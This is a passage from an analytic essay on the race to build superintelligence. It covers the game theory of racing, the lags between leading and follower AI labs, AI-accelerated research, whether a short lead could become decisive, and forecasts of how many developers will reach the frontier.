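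A company that doesn't believe the race is unwinnable can race for ordinary reasons. It may think its engineers will solve the control problem, or it may not look beyond the next model it can sell. Most companies also don't expect anyone to bomb them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that people are behaving as if they were in a race, but doubts that going fast clearly serves even their own interests. The number of companies racing is therefore poor evidence that the race is worth winning.

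China's government may not be racing. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign in its public statements or behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and companies linked to the United States. Washington has also allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China, which doesn't fit that story. But in 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese company, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push Beijing into joining one.

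A contender can also believe the argument and race anyway, if it expects others to race and would rather lead than follow. Some officials might rather risk death than accept defeat, as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" suggested. The people who decide may also gain personally from a victory, while everyone would suffer from a catastrophe.

The more contenders there are, the harder it is to trust that all of them will hold back. In the table's example with a 20 percent risk, you should hold back if you are at least 44 percent sure that nobody else will race. Suppose each rival has an 80 percent chance of holding back, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 51 percent, so you should hold back too. With a fourth, the chance falls to 41 percent and you should race, even though nobody has become greedier or less worried about catastrophe.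 This assumes that one racing rival is about as bad as several.

Among those who do believe the argument, the leaders may slow down first, as in the case of subversion, if they have the most to lose and the best chance of winning at a careful pace. Fewer contenders would still be racing, but they would be the ones most tempted to cut corners.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that states should share their safety research even if they can't agree to stop. No country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for much the same reason. If both sides are going to race anyway, sharing is clearly worthwhile, since cutting the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent improves each side's result in the table from −18 to −4.5. But the lower risk also turns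 the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, so two states that had been holding back out of fear might start to race.

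## Does the first developer keep its lead?

How much a company or state should risk to come first depends on how long first place lasts. If rivals catch up within months, they share the prize, but if the winner pulls further ahead every month, it may keep the whole prize for good. The same initial lag between the winner and its rivals can lead to either outcome, depending on how AI's abilities grow.

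### What a three-month lag is worth

Suppose the leader's AI doubles in ability every six months, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. The leader is always half a doubling ahead, so its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. In general, if the lag is *L* and the doubling time is *d*, the ratio is 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>, however long the growth continues.

Now suppose that growth accelerates towards a limit date *T*, so that ability at time *t* is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*). This is the hyperbolic growth that recursive self-improvement might produce for a while. The leader's advantage is then

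1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*).

With the same three-month lag, the leader's AI is 1.25 times as capable as the rival's when the leader is twelve months from *T*, 4 times as capable at one month, and about 14 times as capable at one week. Growth would have to slow before *T*, and the rival would then begin to catch up, so the outcome depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible while the gap is wide.

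In both cases the rival stays exactly three months behind, so a chart of the lag in days would be flat all the way to *T*. Short lags are therefore reassuring only if progress isn't accelerating.

The lag grows if the leader speeds up and the follower doesn't. Suppose a follower is three months behind, and today the leader doubles its pace while the follower keeps its own. In a year, the follower will be at a level the leader reached seven and a half months earlier, but at its own pace it will need another fifteen months to reach the level the leader has by then. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the first gap backward-looking and the second forward-looking. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking, because a forward-looking gap is a forecast. In this example, a published lag would be only half the time the follower needs.

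### How long the lags are

Raschka's figures show no steady trend in how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026.

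Followers are further behind in hacking, and the case for a quick decisive advantage rests mostly on that ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on two slightly earlier models and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they were four to seven months behind. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

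The gap between countries has been wider than the gap in these open-weight figures. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and at times by as much as 14. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index in that period was American.

Followers look closer than they are for two reasons. First, developers can tune their models to well-known tests, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests that anyone can download and eight to ten months on private ones. Second, the best score rises in jumps, when new models are released. Suppose the best closed model scored 300 for a year, and a new one reached 320 two months ago. An open-weight model that scores 301 today counts as two months behind by Raschka's method, although it is barely better than a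 model that is more than a year old.

The leading closed developers are closer to each other. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on October 23, 2026, with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Five days later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, took first place. By early December, Anthropic led again with Fable 5.2.

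These rankings cover models that outsiders can test, but the labs' unreleased models seem to be close too. In late October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. If so, the model can't have copied OpenAI's published result. But a single problem is a coarse test of how close the labs are, because a lab three months ahead might have been able to solve it in July but not tried.

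### How followers catch up

A follower can learn some of what it needs from the leader. Labs publish papers, researchers change employers, and a start-up founded by people from a leading lab begins with much of what they learned there. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to look. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged this when he published data on his company's training progress in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki wrote that the data gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures justified publishing it.

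A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This costs much less than working out independently how to produce good answers. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close through large-scale distillation and loopholes in American export controls. Anthropic would gain from stricter rules on both, so its account isn't neutral. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026), American AI companies want the government to regulate distillation.

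Distillation works only on models that the follower can use. A lab that kept its best model to itself would prevent followers from distilling it, but would give up the revenue from selling it. So followers' lag, measured while leaders are selling their best models, may not hold if leaders stop.

The third source of help is algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same ability from less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power can match the leader's current model in about 15 months. If the follower's supply of chips also grows 2.5-fold a year, it needs about ten months.

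In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A seven-month average lag is therefore shorter than one would expect from general gains in efficiency. Distillation might explain the difference, or Chinese labs might simply be better at economising. Total spending is also an imperfect guide to how much is spent on a single model, since much of it pays for serving customers.

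Training a leading model may take less computing power than outsiders assumed. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about five times that many in 2025, yet Claude models released less than a year later scored well above it. The pseudonymous backslashN worries in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that developers with modest, unmonitored clusters could soon build dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the models, and that the strongest ones probably took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

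Cheaper training methods help followers only if they learn how to use them. If the leader discovers such a method and keeps it secret, its lead grows.

### Signs that the leaders are pulling away

The best unreleased models may be much better than the best public ones. Anthropic has trained three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Fable 5.2. Followers three months behind Fable 5.2 are further behind the November model, though their own unreleased models may also be better than their public ones.

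The leading developers also use these models to do research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI agents.

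METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's progress over the year to October 2026 was about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted material that could help other developers.

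Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling the pace of AI progress implies. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both research work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement takes nine times as much research work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Its staff informally estimate about twelve times. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

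By the same arithmetic, a follower falls behind much more slowly than the difference in research speed suggests. Suppose half of ordinary progress comes from algorithms. A leader whose researchers work nine times as fast then progresses twice as fast as before. A follower whose weaker AI makes its researchers only four times as fast progresses 1.5 times as fast as before. The gap between them grows each year by six months of progress at the old rate.

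The lags between public models have not grown even that much so far. If the leader's pace had doubled in October 2025 and a follower three months behind had not sped up, the follower's lag would have grown to about seven and a half months by October 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Either followers have sped up too, or they are copying more, or the leaders' gains are mostly in models that outsiders can't test.

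Some people doubt that AI is causing the acceleration. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that faster coding speeds up research much less than it seems to. If researchers spend half their time on other work that coding can't replace, even instant coding only doubles what they produce. Others at METR disagree.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer, and it took the lead. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. On this reading, each company sped up once, from the same improvement, and the lead changed hands because Anthropic made it later. The next company to make it would catch up in the same way.

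OpenAI's pretraining losses have prompted a similar argument. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before its developer trains it further to reason or to be helpful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models, tested on the company's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that the faster fall was a one-off recovery. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March as two years of research arriving at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up after a delay, and the faster fall is weak evidence of how quickly it will progress next.

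A lead in loss also isn't the same as a lead in ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in two broader indices of ability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

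Chips and customers are harder to copy than a training method. If AI does more of the research, developers will need computing power for research as well as for training runs, and a country or company with a tenth of the chips can run a tenth as many AI researchers of the same kind. China's shortage of chips could then matter more than it has so far. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed labs could also pull ahead by training their models continually on feedback from users. Developers of models that people download and run themselves mostly don't see that feedback.

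### Could a modest lead be decisive?

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead could be decisive even without a sudden jump in ability. The outcome of a conflict depends on how much progress separates the two sides, and the faster progress is, the more of it a lead of a given length represents. If a 30-year lead in military technology would be decisive at the old pace, a three-year lead would be enough at ten times that pace, and a lead of under four months would be enough at a hundred times.

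Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, makes an economic version of the argument, in which one country could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. Suppose AI and robots build more AI and robots, so that an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. A country that starts with an output of 100 then grows faster than one that starts with 80, even if both follow the same growth rule and the smaller one makes no mistakes. By the time the larger economy has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one has grown almost fivefold, and the leader's share of their combined output has risen from 56 percent to 96 percent.

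Both arguments hold only if the two sides develop separately. Selling AI abroad speeds up growth for the leader's customers, and leaked ideas speed it up for everyone. The leader could guard its ideas and refuse to sell its AI, but it would lose income and might alarm its rivals into sabotage. The arguments also hold only if the fast growth lasts. If it stops after the leader has grown tenfold, the leader's share in Davidson's case reaches only about 78 percent, and the follower can still catch up.

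How much a lead matters also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If a lab needs three months to train a better successor, a three-month lead puts it one round ahead. If AI can improve itself in a day by rewriting the software around it, the same lead puts the lab about ninety rounds ahead. Today's large training runs take months, which favours followers, but improvements that don't need a new run come faster.

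A follower can also hurt the leader without matching it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, though more than six months behind in hacking, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A country with such a model could threaten to retaliate against a stronger country. The threat helps deter an attack if the leader's defences are imperfect, but much less if the leader's AI has already repaired them.

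The usual historical comparison is with the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first in July 1945, the Soviet Union in August 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. America's four-year monopoly, which Soviet spies helped to end, didn't let it dictate terms to Moscow, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because it chose not to use them against the Soviet Union. This is evidence that even a long lead in a weapon that looks decisive may not settle a rivalry. The case for a decisive lead in AI, however, depends on the leader's research speeding up. The atomic monopoly gave the United States time to build a larger stockpile, but having bombs didn't help its scientists design new ones faster.

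RAND lists whether a decisive advantage is possible among five main uncertainties for American strategy, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473*, and recommends spending money now to keep several options open. In its analysis, racing for dominance makes sense only if such an advantage is achievable and the United States could keep it.

### What would settle it

The most useful measurement would compare labs' best models, released or not, on the same secret tests every month. It would show the true lag between labs and how fast each one advances from a given level. Suppose the leader reached some level in March and a follower reached it in June. If the follower then advances as fast as the leader did from that level, its speed comes from its AI, and it will stay three months behind. If it advances more slowly, the leader has something the follower can't copy, such as chips or secret methods,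 and the lag will grow. If it advances faster, it is on course to overtake the leader.

Labs would also need to measure how much more efficient their software becomes when they double their research effort with a fixed supply of chips. If efficiency more than doubles, AI that does research can keep accelerating without new chips. If it less than doubles, each round brings a smaller gain than the last, and growth from software alone fades. Labs could then judge whether the advantage from a three-month lag is likely to stay near a fixed ratio, such as 1.4 under steady doubling, or to keep growing, as it does from 1.25 to 4 when progress accelerates towards a limit date.

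Published loss curves are a first step towards measuring the lag between companies. Two weeks after Pachocki released OpenAI's, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released his company's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But two curves are comparable only if both labs test their models on the same text, and OpenAI tested its models on its own code. Kaplan notes that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor its figures. If its rivals did the same, the evaluators could publish the lag between the companies without revealing how any of them achieved its results.

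## How many developers there are and how many are forecast to reach the frontier

The value of a lead also depends on how many rivals there are. Published counts of AGI developers range from four to 72, mostly because people count different things.

### Everyone who tries

The most inclusive counts come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. A research and development project qualified if it aimed at AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, whatever its chance of success, and small and large projects counted equally.

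Baum worked from what the projects had published. He called his count of 45 projects a lower bound because he might have missed some, and he warned that public statements could mislead. For example, most corporate projects did not list profit as a goal, though he presumed many were pursuing it.

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the exercise and found 72 projects in 37 countries. That is 60 percent more than three years earlier, but the field may have grown by less, because an improved method helped them find more projects and describe them more precisely.

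Both surveys are out of date. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not exist when the second one came out, and nobody had yet trained a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations. OpenAI first reached that level with GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. A few researchers with a theory could count as an AGI project in 2020, and they still could. But a serious attempt now needs so many chips that aiming for AGI is, by itself, a poor guide to who might succeed.

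Early in 2025, Aguirre listed eight companies pursuing AGI. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, covers six more start-ups, which brings a rough count for late 2026 to 14. This too is a lower bound, because it leaves out Moonshot AI, which makes the best open-weight model, and anyone who keeps quiet about their aims. The count may also include a company that doesn't belong, because FutureSearch is unsure whether Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's start-up, is an AGI company.

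None of the 14 is a government, but governments can take part without running their own projects. Britain's Sovereign AI fund owns a stake in Ineffable Intelligence, one of the six start-ups. Google, one of the older contenders, is an investor in two of the new ones, Ineffable and Discovery Loop.

### Where to draw the line

Counting the developers at the frontier requires a rule about who is close enough. One option is a fixed threshold of training compute, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations that the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". A developer that passes a fixed threshold stays past it, so the count can only rise, even if the newcomers are years behind. By June 2025, Epoch AI knew of more than 30 models above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

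A relative threshold rises as the largest training run grows, so the number of developers that meet it can fall even if none closes down. The threshold might be a tenth or a hundredth of the computation used in the largest run to date. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer that matches today's largest run and never does a larger one will fall below a tenth of the largest in 19 months, and below a hundredth in a little over three years.

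A third kind of rule limits the frontier to a fixed number of places. Epoch AI calls a model a frontier model if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out, and FutureSearch uses the top five on a recognised index of ability. If the places go to developers, the count is always five, but if they go to models, one company could hold several places and the count might be only two or three. Either way, a sixth developer as good as the fifth would not change the count, so a top-five rule can show who is at the frontier but not whether it is getting more crowded.

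Finally, one can require a short lag, as in the earlier example, where a four-month cut-off included Moonshot AI and excluded Amazon. Unlike the top-five rule, this rule doesn't limit how many developers can qualify.

Applying the compute rules to December 2026 requires the size of the largest training run. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's estimates, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the largest, at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained the seven largest models with estimates.

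| Test | Cut-off in December 2026 | Developers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Aims to build AGI | None | At least 14 |
| Fixed compute, lower line | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Probably eight or more |
| Fixed compute, higher line | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Probably OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, perhaps others |
| A hundredth of the largest run | 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Much the same as at 10<sup>25</sup> |
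| A tenth of the largest run | 9.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Much the same as at 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Top five developers on an index | The fifth-best score | Five |

The fixed and relative cut-offs agree now only because the largest run is just under 10<sup>27</sup>. If the largest run grew 4.3-fold in the next year, the relative cut-offs would rise to about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a developer that stayed at 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> would meet the higher fixed cut-off but not the higher relative one.

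The figure of eight or more developers is inferred from access to chips. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, it began with seven developers known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Adding Anthropic, which was not on that list and rents much of its computing power, makes eight. Epoch AI looked for lesser-known developers by checking whether their models scored as well as the weaker models known to exceed that threshold. This method worked while a good score required a large training run, but as training becomes more efficient, it will pick up models that score well despite using less compute.

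### When the best models are not the largest

Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs complicates counting developers by compute. Anthropic has the top model on the index that Raschka used, yet most of the models it released in 2026 would fall below the fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Anthropic clarified in a follow-up, cited in backslashN's thread, that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, so they do not leave out a large share of the compute. Anthropic probably still meets the threshold, because its strongest models may have used more compute. But if most of a leading developer's models fall below the threshold, a smaller developer's failure to reach it is weak evidence that the smaller developer is behind.

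IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training FLOPs alone could miss some capable models. Anthropic had called that level a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish thinks the change might affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. He added that regulators should also look at what a model can do and how much it speeds up research.

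Lowering the threshold helps for a while. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and under 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two. A tenfold lower threshold would therefore cover models of today's ability for about 15 months longer.

Ranking developers by compute and by ability also produces different names. The seven largest estimated training runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. On October 23, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Google led Artificial Analysis's ranking by ability. Only OpenAI and Google are on both lists. Some of the mismatch may come from missing data, since about half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. A count of developers above 10<sup>26</sup>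 therefore depends partly on which developers' compute outsiders can estimate well.

Developers can also be grouped by income and spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* tracks the computing power of five leading labs and, separately, the income of China's six leading AI firms. Those six together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Several of the Chinese firms make models close to the best, so a developer can be near the frontier in ability despite earning far less than the leaders. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

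### Forecasts that have come due

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of future events. In May 2023, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred asked its forecasters *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* According to Manifold, a prediction market that copied a related question, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind met Metaculus's definition of a frontier lab in April 2023. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have met it if they had used about ten times as much computing power for training.

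In November 2025, a few weeks before the question closed, the combined forecast was six labs. A related page, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), gives a range of 4.6 to 8.1 around it. By then, the labs that would count at the end of December already existed and had mostly trained their models. The remaining uncertainty was almost all about the present, because forecasters didn't know how large everyone's training runs had been or how the definition would apply to them.

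Whether six was a good forecast depends on how close a lab had to be to the largest training run to count. In September 2025 the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). If the cutoff was a tenth of that, 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about six labs is plausible. Six was probably too low if the cutoff was a hundredth, 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, because more than 30 models had already used twice that much by June.

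The list of likely newcomers was less accurate than the total. It left out xAI, the most important newcomer, because the company had barely started. Two years later, xAI had the largest known training run. A forecast that Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would join would have given a total of eight, which is within the range, but would also have missed xAI.

Forecasters did better on two questions about where frontier labs would appear by the end of 2025. PeterWildeford (2023) asked, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* The combined forecast was 85 percent, and the answer was yes four months later, by September 2023. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* The combined forecast was 83 percent, and Metaculus settled the question as yes in May 2024. Forecasts like these are often scored by squaring the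 distance between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. These two score 0.02 and 0.03, while always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. But the questions overlap, since a Chinese lab would have settled both, so the results are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than two independent successes would be.

### How many large models

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected how many models would exceed various levels of training compute. Epoch first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest much as they had been since 2010, with adjustments for how many cluster near the top. Finally, it projected how many notable models developers would release each year, drew that many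 at random from this distribution, and counted those above each threshold.

"Notable" models are those that set a new state of the art, attract many citations or matter for a similar reason. Epoch counted only publicly known models and only new training runs. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

Epoch's median projection was about 10 models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its conservative scenario, in which investment stalls after the data centers already under construction, gives about 10 models by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. Its aggressive scenario, in which spending booms and spreads over more developers, gives about 80 by the start of 2027 and 528 by 2030.

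A similar extrapolation to the end of 2028 gives 81 models above 10<sup>26</sup>, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148, and 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup>. Steady growth between Epoch's median figures for 2027 and 2030 would give about 118 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by then, so the two forecasts are compatible.

Both forecasts imply fewer than a hundred developers at the frontier. The median scenario has 235 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by 2030, but only 11 of that year's models use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. If each developer released two of them a year, that would be five or six developers. The conservative scenario has three such models a year, from one or two developers, and the aggressive one has 56. The extrapolation to 2028 gives 6 to 35 models within a factor of ten of the largest. Epoch's median is therefore consistent with a frontier no more crowded than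 today's, although a headline of "over 200 models" could easily suggest that AGI will be in many hands.

The date of Epoch's projection, the start of 2027, is a few weeks away, but missing data will make the projection hard to check. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the true number is lower than outsiders would have guessed, because some of the year's best models fall below the threshold. Epoch's assumption that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year already looks too high. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in September 2025, that growth would have led to 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> a year later, about two and a half times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

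If the largest run keeps growing slowly, fewer models will pass a fixed compute threshold, because even the leaders are using less compute than expected. But the number within a tenth of the leader will rise, because followers will find it easier to keep up.

The slow growth may not last. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10<sup>27</sup> operations before June 2027, and Epoch estimates that GPT-6 Astra fell only 6 percent short. Vladimir Nesov guesses in backslashN's thread that a larger Anthropic model, whose first stage of training the company has postponed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Many developers could still reach a tenth of that, but he had expected a run four times as large, at least in less precise arithmetic.

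### Will new laboratories get there?

Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) is a forecasting question about labs that become leading labs within two years of their founding. xAI's fast start is a precedent. In November 2025 forecasters gave a 45 percent chance to two or three such labs and 40 percent to none or one. By June 2026 the figures were 33 percent for two or three and 50 percent for none or one, as listed beside Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other*.

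The average forecast hardly moved, even though this looks like a loss of faith in newcomers. The expected number of new leading labs was about 2.1 in November and 2.0 in June, using the midpoint of each bracket. With only 33 forecasters in November and 41 in June, a handful of people could account for a change of that size.

FutureSearch made more detailed forecasts for six start-ups that have billions of dollars or the prospect of them. It forecast when each lab would first have a frontier model, how much computing power it would have at the end of 2028, how much money it would have raised by then, and how many senior people it would have hired from the three biggest labs by August 2027. To count as having a frontier model, a lab that publishes its models has to meet the top-five rule. If a lab publishes nothing, credible reporting and independent experts would have to establish that its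 model was good enough.

| Laboratory and founder | Raised so far | Power for computing, end of 2028 | Median date of first frontier model | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | $8 billion | 0.29 GW | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI (Laskin) | $4.6 billion | 0.12 GW | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines Lab (Murati) | Over $2 billion | 0.9 GW | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
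| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | $1.1 billion | 0.16 GW | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop (Dean) | First round still open | 0.21 GW | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | $1 billion | 0.03 GW | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The power figures are medians too, and add up to about 1.7 gigawatts. OpenAI's Stargate program is heading for about ten.

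Safe Superintelligence has the earliest median forecast because of its money and chips. Nvidia invested $5 billion in July and promised early access to its next generation of hardware, which the companies expect to raise the lab's computing power tenfold. The lab has only about 50 staff, and FutureSearch could identify just two of them as former senior staff of the big three labs. Since the lab releases nothing, leaks may be the only way for outsiders to learn that it has reached the frontier.

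Reflection AI's and Thinking Machines' models are easier to judge. Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index in October, when fifth place required 54. Thinking Machines has released Inkling, which would score about 25 on the current scale. Reflection has grown from about 60 people to 230 in a year and rents computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. Thinking Machines has a deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of hardware from early 2027, but FutureSearch thinks it could become an excellent business without ever reaching the frontier.

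The dates for the other three are later partly because the test uses an index built around language models, which may not capture progress made with other approaches. David Silver, who founded Ineffable, wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human writing, and Yann LeCun of AMI Labs doesn't think large language models will lead to human-level AI. If LeCun is right about the technology, his lab could build something remarkable in 2033 and still not have a top-five model by this definition.

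FutureSearch made its forecast for Discovery Loop on the day the company started. It expected the company to use other developers' models to automate research, and to train a flagship model of its own only later, if ever. Dean has since described automated loops that already work on the company's own models, which makes the early end of the forecast range somewhat more likely.

FutureSearch and the Metaculus forecasters seem to disagree about how likely new labs are to reach the frontier within two years of being founded. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection are already more than two years old. Each of the other four turns two before the early end of its forecast range, so FutureSearch gives it less than a 10 percent chance of having a frontier model by then. The Metaculus forecasters thought it about as likely as not that two or more new labs would do this by 2030. They may be counting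 companies that don't exist yet, or Chinese ones, or using a looser definition of "leading" than a top-five place.

FutureSearch's dates are also hard to reconcile with its own view of the race. It expects superhuman AI around 2031 and predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six has anything serious, so it is unclear what a top-five place in 2038 would mean. The later dates make most sense as describing futures in which progress turned out slower. FutureSearch argues that investors in these labs are likewise betting that large language models will level off and that recursive self-improvement won't give the leaders a lead that others can't close. FutureSearch also has an interest in the outcome, because it helped write the timelines behind *AI 2027*, and if newcomers do catch up, those timelines were probably too short.

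### From separate chances to a number

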